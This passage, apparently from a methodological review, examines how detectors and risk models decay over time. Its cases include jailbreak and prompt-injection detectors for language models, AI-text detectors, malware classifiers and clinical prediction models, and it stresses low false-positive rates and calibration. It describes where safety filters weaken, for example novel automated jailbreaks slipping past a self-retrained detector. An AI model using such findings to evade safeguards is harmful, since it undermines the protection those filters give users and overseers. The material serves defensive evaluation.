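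Performance can fall within months when attackers keep finding new methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to detect jailbreaks using the first month's prompts, then left it unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, averaged over 28-day windows.

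This fall is smaller in points than most of those in Wild-Time, but errors grew by a far larger factor, with about 27 times as many jailbreaks getting past the detector. The number that get through is usually what matters for a safety filter.

How far these numbers apply to real traffic is uncertain, because Piet and colleagues simulated part of the change over time. They drew 3,000 of the jailbreaks, ten a day, from only 76 originals, with probabilities based on the votes each had received on a website that listed them. Much of the measured drift is therefore a change in the popularity of these prompts, and real use could have shifted faster or slower. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or write prompts to evade it, so the test leaves out one of the main reasons to expect performance to fall in security applications.

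### How much retraining recovers

Much of the drop in many tasks comes from the model being outdated, so the obvious remedy is newer data. Wild-Time tested a limited version of this, without using data from after the cut-off, by training models on the years in order so that their last updates came from the most recent ones. This raised out-of-time accuracy on arXiv papers from 45.9% to 50.3%, but lowered it on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. None of the twelve alternatives to standard training that Yao and colleagues tested was consistently better across the six tasks.

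Piet and colleagues let the detector learn from new data as it arrived. The difficulty is that new prompts come without labels, and paying people to label all of them every week would cost too much. They therefore used the detector's own decisions:

1. Train the detector on the first month, with labels that people have checked.
2. Let it classify all the prompts that arrive in the following week.
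3. Add those prompts to the training data and treat the detector's decisions as correct labels.
4. Retrain on everything collected so far, and use the new version for the next week.

The table shows sensitivity over the whole test period.

| Detector | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
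| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter false-positive rate, retraining the detector weekly on its own labels cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Human labels gave no further improvement. Over ten training runs, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, with an interval of 2 points either way, while the retrained detectors varied by less than 0.1 points. Monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining on the final month of data.

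Self-labelling works if each week's jailbreaks are similar enough to earlier ones for the current detector to label them correctly. When Piet and colleagues started from one week of checked labels instead of a month, the self-labelled detector could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 1%, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught without any retraining. Retraining less often lowered this further, to 96.7% for monthly retraining and 96.3% for every two months. With human labels, the same one-week start gave 99.7% to 99.8%. Later versions of the self-labelled detector evidently learned from the labelling mistakes of earlier ones.

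Retraining on less data, or retraining only part of the network, also removed the gain. Using only the half of the data about which the detector was least certain gave a sensitivity of 97.8% at a 1% false-positive rate, again no better than not retraining. Retraining only the final layer on the detector's own labels lowered sensitivity from 96.4% to 95.6%, although retraining the same layer on human labels gave 99.9%.

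Self-labelling fails when jailbreaks change abruptly. Piet and colleagues tested the self-labelled detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that do not appear in their dataset, and it caught 9% of one and 12% of the other. The detector would then be retrained with the jailbreaks it missed labelled as harmless. The 99.7% therefore applies to gradual change among mostly familiar jailbreaks, and a company would need another way to detect new kinds.

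### Cases with little or no decay

Wild-Time also tested a weather dataset but left it out because performance barely fell. The task was to sort measurements into nine classes of rainfall. A model trained on October 2018 to April 2019 was 46.1% accurate on the following May to August, compared with 47.6% for a model trained on data from all the months. The change of season therefore lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Benchmarks built to study decay rarely include results like this, so the published record probably makes decay look more common than it is.

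Some detectors avoid decay because they rely on something that stays the same. Piet and colleagues built a second system that judges a prompt by the responses it produces rather than by its wording. Its performance stayed constant over the whole period, but it was less sensitive than the fixed detector. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, or 95.9% of those that produced a harmful response. At the same false-positive rate, the fixed detector still caught 97.5% of attempts in the final month, after nine months of decay. The second system did better only on the two unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, where it caught 40% and 59%.

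In *LLMTrace*, a collection of English and Russian texts, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) found no sign that text from newer language models is harder to detect, though rapid decay would seem likely because new models appear every few months. They trained two detectors to mark the AI-written passages in texts of mixed authorship, then compared the F1 score for each language model with its release date. F1 rose by 0.109 for each later year of release with one detector (p = 0.00024) and by 0.045 with the other, a rise that could easily be chance.

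They warn against reading this as a benefit of recency. The oldest models in the test are small ones, such as the first 7-billion-parameter Llama, that were rare in the detectors' training data. Both detectors had F1 scores below 0.5 on models with up to 8 billion parameters, though on only 32 texts. On the leading commercial models, which accounted for 4,539 of the 4,716 texts, the detectors scored 0.83 and 0.86. A fair test would compare old and new models of similar size and type, which is not possible with this collection.

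The same language models wrote both the training and the test texts, so this design isn't an out-of-time test either. In a separate experiment that comes closer to one, Tolstykh and colleagues removed all of one developer's models from the training data, then tested a whole-text detector on one of the missing models. F1 fell by 0.011 for DeepSeek and 0.002 for Mistral, and rose by 0.005 for Llama. An unfamiliar source is therefore not necessarily hard to detect, at least if the training data contains many other models from the same years.

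A test on newer language models gave mixed results. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained detectors on measurable features of writing, such as sentence length and the variety of grammatical patterns. They used two public collections of human and AI-written texts, PAN CLEF and COLING, and tested the best detector from each on 2,038 texts by three language models released after both collections were complete. The table shows the share of AI-written texts each detector missed.

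| Source of the AI-written texts | PAN CLEF detector | COLING detector |
|---|---|---|
| Test texts from the detector's own collection | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The PAN CLEF detector missed fewer texts by two of the newer models than by the older ones, but more than ten times as many by GPT-5.2. Its overall miss rate on the new texts was 9.1%, which depends on how many texts came from each model. If the new texts had come equally from DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with none from GPT-5.2, the rate would have been 0.6% and the detector would have appeared to improve over time.

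The COLING detector's low miss rates are less informative than they seem, because a detector that flags most texts will miss few AI-written ones, whatever their date. According to the counts in the paper's error analysis, the detector wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts from its own collection, or 74%. The new test set contained no human texts, so it can't show whether either detector's false-positive rate had changed.

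A change of source can also matter more than a change of date. When Pudasaini and colleagues tested the PAN CLEF detector on the COLING texts, its F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.77. The two collections differ in subject, length and style. PAN CLEF includes fiction and disguised writing, while COLING includes Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. If the GPT-5.2 texts also differed from the training texts in such ways, some of the 23.3% is due to those differences rather than to GPT-5.2 being newer.

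## Sensitivity at low false-positive rates

Detectors for rare events have to run at very low false-positive rates. If 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, a company that wrongly flags 1% of harmless files gets about ten false alarms for every malicious file. At 0.1% it gets about one. The company therefore needs to know what share of next year's malicious files it will catch at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower. AUC is a poor guide to that because it averages sensitivity over every possible false-positive rate.

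### Two bell curves

Suppose the scores of harmless files follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of malicious files follow another with mean $m$ and the same standard deviation. (These scores can be any number, so they are not probabilities.) If we subtract the score of a random harmless file from that of a random malicious one, the difference is also normal, with mean $m$ and variance 2. AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

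$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For a false-positive rate of $a$, the company puts its threshold at $z_a$, the score that a share $a$ of harmless files exceed. The share of malicious files above the same threshold is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi(m - z_a)$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, $z_a$ is 3.09. The table compares a detector in-period, when $m = 4$, with the same detector a year later, when malicious files look more like harmless ones and $m = 3$.

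| Measure | $m = 4$ | $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Sensitivity at 10% false positives | 99.7% | 96% |
| Sensitivity at 1% | 95% | 75% |
| Sensitivity at 0.1% | 82% | 46% |
| Sensitivity at 0.01% | 61% | 24% |

AUC falls by only 0.015, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the share of malware that gets through triples, from 18% to 54%. AUC barely reflects this loss because it is the average height of the ROC curve over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of that range, so they can contribute at most 0.001 to AUC. A detector that caught no malware at false-positive rates below 0.1% and all of it at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.999.

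Real scores do not follow bell curves, and sensitivity at a low false-positive rate can be lower than such curves predict. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity. With Llama-2 as the protected model, a detector called MTK had an AUC of 0.942 on SAA jailbreaks, which add a suffix to a harmful request. Two bell curves with that AUC would give a sensitivity of 72% at a false-positive rate of 5%, but MTK's sensitivity was 11%. The SAA prompts are near copies of one another, and most of their scores fell just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased sensitivity to 100%.

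Which of two detectors is better can also depend on the false-positive rate, so the one with the higher AUC may catch fewer attacks at a strict threshold. With Llama-3 as the protected model, MTK had an average AUC of 0.962 over twelve families of jailbreak, against 0.938 for a simple linear classifier trained on the same kind of internal activity. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, MTK caught 74% of jailbreaks and the linear classifier caught 68%. At 1%, MTK caught 17% and the linear classifier caught 42%.

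### Frozen thresholds

So far the threshold has given exactly the false-positive rate it was meant to give. In practice the company has to choose it before next year's files arrive. Suppose it freezes the threshold at 3.09, and then a change in common software raises every score by 0.5, for harmless and malicious files alike. The order of the files is the same as before, so the ROC curve and the AUC are too. But the share of harmless files above the threshold is now

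$$1 - \Phi(3.09 - 0.5) = 0.48\%$$

The threshold produces a false-positive rate nearly five times the 0.1% it was set for. The company gets the following results for a million files, 1,000 of them malicious.

| What changes | AUC | Delivered false-positive rate | Malicious files caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ($m = 4$) | 0.998 | 0.1% | 819 | 999 | 45% |
| Malicious scores fall by 1 | 0.983 | 0.1% | 464 | 999 | 32% |
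| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.48% | 921 | 4,791 | 16% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.017% | 659 | 165 | 80% |

When all scores rise, sensitivity increases from 82% to 92%, but the 102 extra malware detections come with about 3,800 extra false alarms. A report that gave only sensitivity would make this change look like an improvement. When all scores fall, the company gets fewer alerts and higher precision but misses almost twice as much malware.

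Testers can hide all this by choosing the threshold again on the later data. With every score 0.5 higher, a new threshold of 3.59 gives 82% sensitivity at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the same as the in-period result. Nobody could have chosen 3.59 at the cut-off, because it depends on labels from the test period. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) describe a milder version of the problem in evaluating their own prompt-injection detector. To compare it with competitors at equal false-positive rates, they picked thresholds on the same cases they then scored. They call this "double-dipping" and warn that it slightly overstates their results, though their headline figure uses a single threshold chosen on other data. Their warning concerns chance variation within one collection, but on later data the threshold can also be wrong because the scores have shifted.

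The damage from a shifted threshold depends on the base rate, and many test sets contain a much higher share of positives than occurs in practice. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) sets out a protocol for a test set that is half malware. It fixes the thresholds on the last weeks before the test period and adds a second analysis that removes malware from each test week until the ratio is realistic, such as 1 malicious file to 55 harmless ones, which an earlier study described as close to the level on company computers. Here is the precision of the bell-curve detector at three base rates, before and after all scores rise by 0.5.

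| Malicious to harmless files | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 1 to 55 | 94% | 78% |
| 1 to 999 | 45% | 16% |

On the balanced test set, precision hardly moves.

### A malware detector over eleven months

In a November 2026 experiment, Canale (2026) measured the rates achieved on real files. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes the experiment, which used BODMAS, a public collection of data on 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows files from August 2019 to September 2020. Canale trained LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, on the first three months. He set the threshold to give a 0.1% false-positive rate on the training period, then scored each of the eleven later months separately. For comparison, he also retrained the model every month. The table shows six of the test months.

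| Month | AUC | Sensitivity | Delivered false-positive rate | New families' share of malware | Sensitivity on new families | Sensitivity, retrained | Delivered rate, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2019 | 0.9993 | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.3% | 70% | 97.8% | 0.05% |
| Jan 2020 | 0.9995 | 98.5% | 0.35% | 1.8% | 78% | 99.1% | 0.34% |
| Feb 2020 | 0.9986 | 98.6% | 0.62% | 2.3% | 75% | 95.9% | 0.03% |
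| May 2020 | 0.9998 | 97.6% | 0.05% | 11.9% | 96% | 99.2% | 0.08% |
| Jul 2020 | 0.9995 | 96.2% | 0.06% | 18.1% | 94% | 99.5% | 0.19% |
| Sep 2020 | 0.9997 | 96.2% | 0.10% | 11.7% | 89% | 99.5% | 0.12% |

The fixed model's AUC never dropped below 0.9986 in any of the eleven months, yet its threshold delivered 0.35% in January and 0.62% in February. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its precision would have been 66% in November and 14% in February. (Canale describes this as drift in calibration, although he measured the false-positive rate and not whether the model's probabilities were right.)

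AUC sometimes moved in the opposite direction to performance at this threshold. It was higher in September than in November, but in September the model caught less malware and wrongly flagged a larger share of harmless files. The September ROC curve was therefore lower in the only region that matters to someone using this threshold.

Chance can account for the smaller differences. BODMAS averages about 5,500 harmless files a month, so a rate of 0.1% means five or six false alarms. A normal month could have from about two to eleven, or rates of 0.04% to 0.2%. January's rate implies about 19 false alarms and February's about 34, too many for chance to explain. In November the threshold produced half the intended rate, so it was not simply too low from the start.

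New malware families grew from 1.3% of the malware in November to 18.1% in July. The fixed model caught 70% to 96% of their files, compared with 97% to 99% for known families, but the 70%, from November, is based on only about 50 files and is very uncertain. New families explain only part of the lost sensitivity. By the table's figures, they made up about 30% of the malware the model missed in July. The rest came from families in its training data, and its sensitivity on those families had fallen from about 98% in November to 97%.

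Monthly retraining helped more with sensitivity than with false alarms. In September the retrained model missed 0.5% of malware and the fixed model missed 3.8%. But in January retraining made almost no difference to the delivered false-positive rate, which was 0.34% against 0.35% for the fixed model. Something about that month's harmless files was apparently new, and a model trained on earlier months could not have learned it. The retrained model's false-positive rate dropped to 0.03% in February, when its training data included January's files. Sensitivity means little without the false-positive rate delivered at the same threshold. The retrained model's February sensitivity was 2.7 points below the fixed model's, but the fixed model flagged about twenty times as many harmless files, so the two sensitivities are not comparable.

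Canale recommends tracking the number of alerts the threshold produces as well as the AUC. A company can count alerts the same day, while AUC requires labels, which can take months. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the fixed model would have flagged about 0.15% of all files in November and 0.72% in February, an increase an operator would notice at once. However, a real wave of malware would also raise the count, so the count alone can't identify the cause.

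### When a threshold carries over

In other tests, the delivered false-positive rate stayed near its target. Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, used 3.7 million Windows files that the antivirus company Avast saw between July and December 2019. They trained neural networks on four weeks of files, set the threshold on held-out files from the same weeks, and tested on the following week. They did the same with EMBER2018, a public collection of about a million files, training on three months and testing on the next. The targets were 0.1% for Avast's files and 1% for EMBER2018, and the delivered rates were mostly slightly higher. The few exceptions included October in EMBER2018 and the week of 21 October in the Avast files. In those two periods, all three training methods they compared exceeded the target by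 similar amounts, so the cause was probably the files and not the models.

These conditions are easier than Canale's, because each threshold had to last only a week or a month before the researchers replaced it. They are also closer to how an antivirus company works. Bošanský and colleagues measured sensitivity over a longer horizon. Models trained in July and early August caught only 60% to 75% of the malware in some October weeks, while models trained on September data caught over 95%. At the end of November, the old models were back above 80%. The BODMAS model kept nearly all its sensitivity for eleven months, and its problem was false positives instead. A good result on one rate therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

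A threshold that holds up over time can still fail on data from a new source. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports on S1Mal, a detector that uses language models built to return probabilities instead of text. With a threshold fixed at a 1% false-positive rate, S1Mal kept its sensitivity over nine monthly tests without retraining. It caught 91.6% of malware in a month when a comparison detector dropped to 84.0%. On SOREL-20M, a collection from another source and period, S1Mal caught only 54.8% at the same threshold. It still ranked above the comparison detector there, so the paper recommends keeping the model and setting a new threshold on files from the new source.

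The same paper includes a real case of scores moving together. Withholding one kind of input, the text strings found inside each file, raised the comparison detector's scores. At the frozen threshold, the detector caught 61.3% of the malware instead of 52.6%, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.2% to 2.6%. A broken data feed could have the same effect in live use, and for a while it would look like better detection.

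For jailbreak detectors, the delivered false-positive rate depends heavily on where the harmless prompts come from. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions that people wrote for training language models. They then applied the thresholds to ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts to a chatbot, where MTK's delivered rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the protected model. On a second collection of real prompts, the delivered rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. With only 200 prompts, chance alone could have pushed a rate to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of real prompts, the delivered rate was lower, so the kind of prompt matters more here than the number.

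MTK's sensitivity also depended on the source of the prompts used to set its threshold. With the Dolly threshold, it caught 96.5% of jailbreaks aimed at Llama-2 but also flagged 23.6% of ToxicChat's harmless prompts. With a threshold set on real prompts, the false-positive rate fell to 5.4% and the sensitivity to 57.0%. Thresholds transferred better between the two collections of real prompts, though not perfectly. Because the prompts differ by source rather than date, these results show how a threshold can fail on the first day of use, before any decay begins. They don't measure how far MTK's sensitivity would then fall, as it did for the jailbreak detector that was 27 times leakier after nine months.

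### How many negative cases a low rate needs

A small test set can't confirm a low false-positive rate, even with no false alarms at all. If the true rate is $r$ and the $n$ negative cases are independent, the probability of seeing no false alarms is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible is usually taken as the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

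To support a claim that a detector's false-positive rate is 0.1% or less, a tester needs about 3,000 negative cases with no false alarms. A detector whose true rate is exactly 0.1% would pass that test only one time in twenty.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested models as filters for prompt injection on 150 attacks and 150 harmless queries. At the default threshold, no model with at least 3 billion parameters flagged any harmless queries. The formula gives an upper limit of 2% for the false-positive rate. Delaunay's 95% interval is 0 to 2.4%; its upper limit is slightly higher because it leaves 2.5% instead of 5% in the upper tail. The true rate could therefore be more than 20 false alarms per 1,000 queries. A filter with that rate would be close to useless for a busy service.

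The paper also reports sensitivity with the threshold set for 1% false positives. On 150 queries, that allows one false alarm, and Delaunay notes that the threshold depends on one or two borderline examples. A single false alarm in 150 is compatible with true rates from 0.02% to 3.7%. At this setting, the decision model Nimble-9B caught 79% of attacks, while Qwen3.5-4B, a general language model asked for a one-word answer, caught 95%, although Nimble-9B had the higher AUC (0.990 against 0.984). The test is too small to show whether their ROC curves really cross or one awkward query moved Nimble-9B's threshold. The best argument for AUC is that it uses every case and so varies less from sample to sample.

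Measuring a rate takes even more data than bounding it. The next table assumes a true rate of 0.1% and gives the range that would contain about 95% of test results.

| Negative cases | Expected false alarms | Measured rate, 95% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 to 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0 to 0.23% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.04% to 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 0.07% to 0.14% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

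The same sample sizes limit how well a company can choose its threshold. With 1,000 harmless files in the validation data, the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate falls next to the highest score among them, so a single unusual file determines it. Harmless files are also rarely independent. If hundreds of them come from one software package, an update may push them all over the threshold, so 3,000 files give less assurance than the formula implies.

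Few published monthly series meet this standard. The jailbreak data that Piet and colleagues collected has roughly 1,800 harmless prompts a month, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about two false alarms. *SEED* (2026), which presents a method for updating malware detectors with few labels, reports sensitivity at four false-positive rates, from 10% down to 0.01%, for each successive batch of data. This shows decay at strict settings far better than one AUC per batch. But by the 3/n rule, the 0.01% setting needs about 30,000 harmless files in each batch, and BODMAS, one of the paper's datasets, has 77,142 files in total. A tester with too few cases can pool several months for the strictest rate, but pooling would have hidden the bad February in Canale's experiment. It is safer to also report monthly results at 1%, and to print the number of false alarms beside every rate.

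### Partial AUC and precision-recall curves

Researchers who want one number for the strict end of the ROC curve sometimes use partial AUC, the area under the curve up to a chosen false-positive rate $a$. Dividing by $a$ turns it into the average sensitivity over that range:

$$\frac{1}{a}\int_0^a \Phi(m - z_u)\,du$$

Another option is the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity over all thresholds. The area under it summarises the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms without counting the many true negatives. The final table gives these measures for the two bell curves.

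| Measure | $m = 4$ | $m = 3$ | $m = 4$, all scores up by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| Average sensitivity, false-positive rates up to 1% | 90% | 63% | 90% |
| Average sensitivity, false-positive rates up to 0.1% | 73% | 36% | 73% |
| Precision-recall area, half of cases positive | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| Precision-recall area, 1 in 1,000 positive | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
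| Delivered false-positive rate, threshold frozen at 3.09 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.48% |

Partial AUC clearly reflects the fall from $m = 4$ to $m = 3$. It does not depend on the base rate, so testers can compare it between months even if malware becomes more common. However, its value depends on the range of false-positive rates chosen. The range here includes rates stricter than the one the company will use, so the average sensitivity up to 0.1% is 73%, while the sensitivity at 0.1% is 82%. Partial AUC also does not make up for a small test set, because the few highest-scoring negatives still set the thresholds across the whole range.

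The precision-recall area also shows the fall, but only at a realistic base rate. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, it shows the fall about as poorly as AUC does. Like precision, it depends on the base rate, so it can decline from month to month only because malware became less common. Testers can avoid this by sampling every month to the same base rate. They can also report sensitivity and false-positive rate, and let readers calculate precision for their own base rate.

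Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity for each family of attack at a stated low false-positive rate, along with the false-positive rate delivered on realistic traffic. They keep AUC as a secondary measure and cite an earlier argument by Carlini and colleagues that it gives weight to high false-positive rates that no security team would accept. The last column of the table supports reporting the delivered rate. The full and partial areas in the table depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't change when all scores rise together. Of these measures, only the rate delivered at the frozen threshold shows that the company now has almost five times as many false alarms.

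## Probabilities that go wrong while the ranking holds

An antivirus company mainly needs a detector that ranks files well and a stable threshold, but doctors and patients often use the predicted risk itself. A surgeon may tell a patient that the risk of dying in an operation is 5%, and the patient may decide based on that figure. A model can keep ranking patients correctly for years while its predicted risks become less and less accurate.

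### When every predicted risk is too high

Suppose a hospital uses an old model to predict complications after surgery, and the model gives only three different risks. Care has since improved, and each patient's odds of a complication are now half what the model predicts.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected complications | Actual complications | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 100 | 33% |
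| 20% | 900 | 180 | 100 | 11% |
| 10% | 1,900 | 190 | 100 | 5.3% |
| All patients | 3,100 | 520 | 300 | 9.7% |

The AUC is 0.69. It would be the same if the model predicted 33%, 11% and 5.3%, because the patients would stay in the same order. But if the hospital gives extra monitoring to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, it monitors 1,200 patients, only 300 of whom have a risk that high.

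Calibration in the large compares the average predicted risk, here 16.8%, with the observed 9.7%. Medical researchers often divide observed events by expected ones, which gives 300 ÷ 520 = 0.58. Two further measures come from fitting a line to the log-odds. Let $\eta$ be the logit of a patient's predicted risk. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* defines the calibration slope as $\beta$ in

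$$\text{logit}\,P(Y = 1) = \alpha + \beta\,\eta$$

and the intercept as the value of $\alpha$ when $\beta$ is fixed at 1. A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. In the example the slope is 1 and the intercept is $\ln(1/2) = -0.69$. A negative intercept means that the predicted risks are too high on average. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, so that high risks are too high and low risks too low. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.58, a prediction of 90% stands for a true risk of 78%, and a prediction of 10% for 22%.

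Both measures can be perfect even when the model's predictions are wrong for some range of risks. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, therefore also recommend plotting a curve of observed against predicted risk, using data from at least 200 patients who had the event and 200 who did not.

The expected calibration error (ECE), which Liu used for click predictions, is 0.071 in the example. This equals the gap between the two averages because all the errors go the same way. ECE has no sign, so it can't show whether risks are too high or too low, and chance inflates it. In a bin of 100 patients whose predicted and true risks are both 10%, the observed rate will differ from 10% by about 2.4 percentage points on average, so a perfect model with bins like this has an ECE of about 0.024. With 10,000 patients in each bin, it would be 0.0024. A model can therefore have a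 worse ECE in a month with fewer patients even if it is just as good. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias is most severe for perfectly calibrated models, and that bins with equal numbers of cases give more accurate estimates than bins of equal width.

Poor calibration can matter more than a small difference in AUC. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that tested two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million UK patients. The NICE Framingham model had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

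### Kidney injury and heart surgery

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained seven kinds of model on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to predict which patients would develop a kidney injury in hospital. They then tested each model on the following nine years. According to the summary by Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, while every model overestimated risk more and more.

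Over those years the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model whose average prediction stayed at the 2003 level would have ended up overestimating the average risk by about a quarter. Admitted patients were also getting older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

Overestimation grew for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network. This pattern may not generalise. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, cites a study of hospital readmissions that found the opposite, with logistic regression having slopes near 1 on later patients while the tree models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93.

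EuroSCORE, the 1999 formula for the risk of dying after heart surgery, was off by a much larger margin in data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Observed mortality | Average predicted risk | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 4.1% | 5.6% | 1.4 |
| End of the period | 2.8% | 7.6% | 2.7 |

The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Fewer patients died, but that explains only part of the change, since a constant average prediction of 5.6% would have been 2.0 times too high by the end. The rest came from a rise in the proportion of patients with characteristics that increase the predicted risk, possibly because surgeons had become more willing to operate on such people as care improved.

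EuroSCORE II replaced the formula in 2012. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, tested it on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019, in three-month windows. The model also overestimated mortality, with between 0.50 and 0.95 observed deaths for each expected one, although its average AUC was 0.86 and its slopes centred on 1. The predictions were already too high at the start and did not get markedly worse, so this was not decay. Testing on a single later window would not have shown whether the model was drifting or had never suited Dutch hospitals. The windows averaged only 103 deaths each, so chance alone could move the ratio by about 20% in either direction.

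### Evidence from systems in use

Unlike either series, Kopanitsa followed models that had changed hospital practice, starting from the day they were switched on. These were the four systems whose missing inputs an earlier section described. They belong to one medical centre in St Petersburg and respectively predict transfer to intensive care, sepsis, a diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and complications within 30 days of a scan. The study compared each system's results before deployment with those from its first six months of use and from the period afterwards.

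| System | AUC: before, first 6 months, later | Slope: before, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A, intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D, scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the AUC barely changed for six months, while the intercepts fell from about 0 to about −0.2. The intercepts later reached −0.36 and −0.41. System D is the exception, since its AUC fell early and by more than any other system's.

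The slope and the AUC are related, however. If scores follow two bell curves a distance $m$ apart, as in the previous section, and that distance shrinks to $m'$, the slope of a model that was well calibrated falls to $m'/m$. System A's drop in AUC from 0.82 to 0.78 implies a slope of 0.84, but its actual slope was 0.71. System D's AUC implies a slope of 0.75, but its actual slope was 0.89. By this rough estimate, system A's probabilities went wrong by more than its weaker ranking explains, while nearly all of system D's problem was its ranking.

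Besides missing inputs, late-arriving data was associated with a lower slope in every system, though weakly in C. Shifts in the base rate had smaller associations with the slope, but base rates in Kopanitsa's systems moved by no more than 0.6 points. The result therefore need not contradict Davis and colleagues, who strongly linked growing overestimation to the falling rate of kidney injury.

The study also did not model how the systems affected care. If alerts led ward teams to prevent some transfers to intensive care, that may explain part of the apparent overestimation.

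Predicted probabilities can also become inaccurate within months. Zhan, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, trained a model on 650 patients who had surgery at a hospital in Nanjing between January 2023 and March 2024. They tested it on 278 other patients from the same period and 152 from the following five months.

| Measure | In-period | Out-of-time |
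|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.905 | 0.881 |
| Slope | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| Intercept | −0.03 | −1.23 |
| Brier score | 0.129 | 0.192 |
| Sensitivity, threshold 50% | 86% | 96% |
| False-positive rate, threshold 50% | 19% | 43% |

The fall in AUC could be chance, but the slope's 95% interval, 0.45 to 0.79, is well below 1. Predicting the average risk for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.25 in both periods, so the model lost half its advantage over that guess. Neither the share of thirsty patients nor any of the model's six inputs differed significantly between the periods, so a hospital monitoring only those would have had no warning. But with 77 thirsty patients and 75 others, the test could have missed moderate differences.

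Whether such changes do harm depends on how people use the model. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, followed models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. No AUC changed significantly from year to year, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. At one hospital, the sepsis rate was 1.7% in both 2018 and 2021, yet the share of patients who triggered an alert at the unchanged threshold rose from 11.9% to 17.2%.

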